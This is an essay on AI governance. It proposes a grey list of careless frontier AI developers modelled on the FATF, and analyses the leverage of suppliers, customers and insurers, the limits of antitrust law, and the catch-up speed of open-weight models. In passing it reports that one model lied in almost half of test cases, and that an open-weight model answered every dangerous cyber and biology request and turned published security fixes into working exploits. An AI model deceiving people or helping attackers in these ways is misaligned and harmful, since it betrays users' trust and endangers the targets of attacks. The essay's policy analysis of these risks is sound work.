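Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute pressed Anthropic in the opposite direction. They criticised its "questionable military engagements" and urged it to adopt stronger safeguards for military use. They could lower its grade but not take away its contracts, as the Pentagon could. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were now seeking defence partnerships, though the last three had once banned military uses of their models.

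## What a grey list of AI developers would need

AI developers face graders, regulators and buyers who make different and sometimes conflicting demands. A grey list would give developers one standard and one known way to get off the list. Suppose a group of governments set up a small agency to run such a list, following the FATF's procedure as closely as it could.

### The standard, the assessor and the threshold

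The agency would need a written standard like the FATF's 40 Recommendations. The EU's code of practice, the Hiroshima code and developers' own safety frameworks all cover many of the same subjects, such as testing models and handling serious risks, but they do not set a common level of safety. xAI's own limit would have allowed it to release a model that lied in almost half of test cases. The agency would have to specify, for example, how many of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack a model may answer. Governments could easily agree in 1990 that banks should keep records for five years, but experts have no such obvious number for AI.

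Someone must then check each developer. FATF evaluators are officials from other countries, whereas a developer's peers are its commercial rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already on sale, a shortcoming that Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The EU is now asking both companies about break-ins that happened during their own tests, so an assessor would also need to see unreleased models and how staff handle them. Government testing institutes have some of the necessary experts. If the agency had no legal right of entry, it could count a developer's refusal as a failed assessment, much as the FATF opens a review of a country that will not take part.

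The FATF decides which countries to review by counting their poor ratings, and gives priority to those with more than $10 billion in financial assets. The agency would need one test for danger and another for carelessness. It might cover only developers with a model that can break into a well-defended computer network, and refer for review any that failed four of 12 requirements. The danger test should stay fixed as models improve, because a model that could do serious harm last year can still do it.

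### From a private warning to removal

The FATF normally gives a country a year to improve before deciding whether to list it. A developer needs less time because it does not have to pass laws. X, for example, restricted Grok's image editing within days in January 2026. The agency might therefore allow 60 days. The agency could have trouble keeping the warning private, because a publicly traded company might have to tell investors. Anthropic has applied to trade its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its first public share sale.

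If the developer had not fixed everything in time, the agency would agree an action plan with the developer's board, as the FATF does with a government. An assessor should be able to retest each item, such as blocking 98 of 100 dangerous requests. The European Commission can already make a developer's commitments binding and fine the developer for breaking them. In most other places, only fear of the consequences of being listed would make the developer keep to its plan.

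The FATF publishes its list three times a year and decides by consensus. The agency would do better to publish as soon as a deadline passed and to decide by majority, because a consensus rule would let the developer's home government block the listing. Masciandaro's suggestion that a blacklist might advertise a country to launderers applies strongly here, because a notice that one company's model readily helps hackers would direct them to it. To avoid this, the agency could name the requirement that the developer had failed and keep the test results confidential.

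Removal from the list could be much quicker than removal from the FATF's, which depends on a visit and a plenary decision. If a developer runs its model on servers it controls, the agency can repeat the tests after a fix, and the fix reaches every user at once. This does not work for an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because people keep the copies they already have. The agency could take that developer off the list only for handling its next model better.

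### Suppliers with a stake in the developer

A bank has a reason to check the FATF's list because its own regulator may fine it for handling dirty money. Companies that supply or buy from a careless AI developer generally face no such fine. How much a listing hurt the developer would depend on whether those companies had other reasons to act on it.

Anthropic's S-1 shows in unusual detail how much a commercial developer depends on others. Anthropic is unlikely to be listed, since it has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, but it serves as an example of the business. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It rents most of this computing power from a few companies, any of which could seriously damage it by cutting it off.

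Google, Amazon and Microsoft have strong financial reasons not to cut off Anthropic if it is grey-listed. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033. A supplier that stopped serving Anthropic would put that income at risk. All three also own part of the company. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) put Amazon's holding at $74.2 billion, based on a February valuation that Anthropic has since far exceeded. If grey-listing reduced the value of that holding by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $7.4 billion before it withdrew any services.

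The same companies sell Claude through their cloud platforms and offer models that compete with it (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). A list that relied on their judgement would be hard to trust, because they would want to protect a careless developer they held shares in and might be glad to see a careful rival fail.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, develops models and also rents computing power to Anthropic under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. From early 2027, either company can cancel them on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended* that this capacity could disappear before its replacements arrive. So one developer will soon be able to take away much of a rival's computing power quickly, whatever the rival's safety record.

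Chip makers could refuse a customer at less cost. Demand for Nvidia's best training chips substantially exceeds supply, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, so Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else. But Nvidia has agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and ProMarket warns that a chip maker may break competition law if it turns away developers it has not invested in. The developer would also keep the chips it already had.

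### Customers, insurers and investors

Business customers can leave faster than suppliers can. In the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue came from businesses that pay by use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can cut back or end their contracts with little or no notice. The research firm Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of the year, although the five largest together provided about a quarter. Losing one customer would therefore do little harm, but a public list could prompt many to reconsider at once.

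Customers might not want to leave a grey-listed developer. A business cares whether a model is reliable and protects its data, but it may never notice if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Anthropic is also offering lower prices to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, and those customers will find it harder to leave.

Governments are fairly small customers, but they can set rules for what other customers buy. The Pentagon's entire $200 million contract, if spent in six months, would have been only about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A rule barring government contractors from using a listed developer's models would affect far more sales. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation works similarly for military systems, and its use against Anthropic shows that a government may have aims other than safety.

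Insurers pay when something goes wrong, so they should want to tell careful developers from careless ones. But many currently prefer to avoid AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude these risks, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that such exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. A blanket exclusion does not reward a developer for being careful.

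Insurers also have little reason to worry about the size of the worst disasters, because an insurer that limits its cover to $500 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Anthropic itself warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to build a proper AI insurance market. If one develops, insurers could use the grey list to set premiums, but they would still price only the damage they cover.

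Investors in Anthropic could withhold money but have few votes. After the share sale, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects the majority of the board, and the partners that supply computing power mainly hold non-voting shares. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and Amazon up to $15 billion. Zinner reports that the conditions on this money concern revenue and computing capacity. A condition about staying off the grey list would be simple to add, but enforcing it would put both investors' existing shares at risk.

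Apple or Google could remove a chatbot from its app store, but this would mainly affect developers with many individual users, because businesses mostly connect to models directly. Individuals could still reach the chatbot through a web browser. Neither company is neutral, since Google makes the Gemini models and Apple uses them for its assistant, Siri.

### What competition law forbids

Customers and suppliers would have more effect if they acted together, but in the United States this could be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, explains that any company may refuse on its own to do business with another, but an agreement among competitors to refuse may be an illegal boycott, especially if together they have market power. It took action against a toy retailer that had persuaded several manufacturers not to supply their full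 range to discount clubs.

If the Frontier Model Forum published a list and its members agreed not to serve anyone on it, members such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be withholding computing power from a company that competes with their own models. A court could see this as the same conduct as in the toy case, though with a better justification.

Safety may not be an adequate defense for an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) describes a case in which an association of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as limits on output, without considering any justification. For most others, they weigh the benefits against the harm. Even a company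 that expected to win would face years of litigation, and if it lost, it might have to pay three times the damages.

In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development (AP 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies have asked for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves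 companies more room to cooperate on safety than this debate suggests.

The Forum's members already share information to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum could also publish a common questionnaire, as the Wolfsberg Group does for banks, and leave each company to decide what to do with the answers, but it should not organise the refusal.

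An independent assessor would reduce the legal risk if it only published its findings and each supplier made its own decision. It would reduce the risk less if rivals paid for it, chose its board or promised in advance to act on its findings. Felstead found a similar problem with plans for a shared auditor that could tell every developer to pause. Although the developers would sign separate contracts, one company's failed test would restrict the others.

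Congress could go further and bar cloud companies from serving a listed developer. Companies that obeyed the ban would not be conspiring. The FATF avoids this problem because its members are mainly governments, and banks can react to its list without agreeing on anything with each other.

### The same list, two laggards

A developer should comply if the expected loss from a listing (pL) exceeds the cost of compliance (C). Take two imaginary laggards with equally capable models. Developer A sells $8 billion of services a year to large companies. Developer B gives its model weights away, sells only $100 million of services a year to large companies and is funded by a rich parent company. Suppose a listing would drive away 15 per cent of each developer's sales to large companies, each lost dollar of sales costs 50 cents of profit, and proper safeguards would cost either developer $200 million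 a year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to large companies | $8 billion | $100 million |
| Sales lost after a listing | $1.2 billion | $15 million |
| Lost profit (L) | $600 million | $7.5 million |
| Chance of listing without reform (p) | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss (pL) | $300 million | $3.75 million |
| Cost of compliance (C) | $200 million | $200 million |

Developer A complies and Developer B does not. A more determined agency would not change B's decision, because B would lose only $50 million even if a listing were certain and drove away every large customer. Nauru similarly had little to lose until the American Treasury threatened the bank that served the islanders. Pressure on B would have to reach its parent's other business or its supply of chips.

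The result for A is less certain than it looks in the table. If a listing drove away less than 10 per cent of A's sales to large companies, the expected loss would fall below $200 million and A would ignore the listing too. Most studies of the FATF's list suggest modest effects, and those effects arise in a system where banks fear fines.

Compliance would probably cost B more than $200 million. A closed developer can watch for misuse and block it, but people who download B's model can remove its safeguards. B might have to stop publishing weights altogether, and would then lose the users it attracts by publishing them.

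If one AI developer reforms, attackers can turn to another developer's less safe model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes such a model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biological tasks, yet in tests by SaferAI it refused none of the requests involving cyberattacks or biology with dangerous uses. If the harm depends on the least careful developer with a capable enough model, persuading one developer to reform achieves little once a less careful one has caught up.

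### Years for a country, months for a model

Monaco joined the grey list about 28 months after evaluators visited and stayed on it for another 28. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones much faster. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general capability index.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber abilities separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

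Suppose a closed developer releases a model in January that can carry out serious cyberattacks. The agency takes two months to assess it and gives the developer another two months to fix it, so a listing could come in May. On AISI's figures for cybersecurity, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between May and August. On Epoch AI's general average, it would appear in the same month as the listing. If the process were as slow as Monaco's, several more generations of models would come out before its first stage ended.

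A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software. But according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Besides finding repairs, defenders will have to distribute them faster.

### Is it worth trying?

The best case for a list is that dangerous abilities tend to appear first in closed models, many of them from companies with large customers to lose. Better safeguards on those models would protect people during the months before open-weight models caught up. A list could also help developers that choose caution. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks. Competitors that carry on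 may win its customers, but they would have less to gain if they were publicly listed for carelessness. Trying a list need not be expensive, since the FATF began with a secretariat of about 15 people, though the agency running it would also need skilled testers and computing power.

The strongest objection to a grey list is that it would put the most pressure on developers that already have a reputation to protect. Other developers could ignore it, and some customers of a listed company might switch to an open-weight model with no effective safeguards. Large developers could absorb the cost of assessments more easily than new rivals, so the administration's complaint about moats has some merit even if the companies are sincere. A government could also use the agency to punish a developer for refusing military work. Customers might take a company's absence from the list as proof that its models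 were safe, even though the agency had tested them for only a few dangers.

These objections are stronger against a list of all developers than against a narrow one. A list limited to highly capable closed models could get a company like Developer A to change its behavior if the list had a legal basis and was backed by a rule for government purchases. Governments would have to act before a company like Developer B published its model weights, because a later listing could not recall them.
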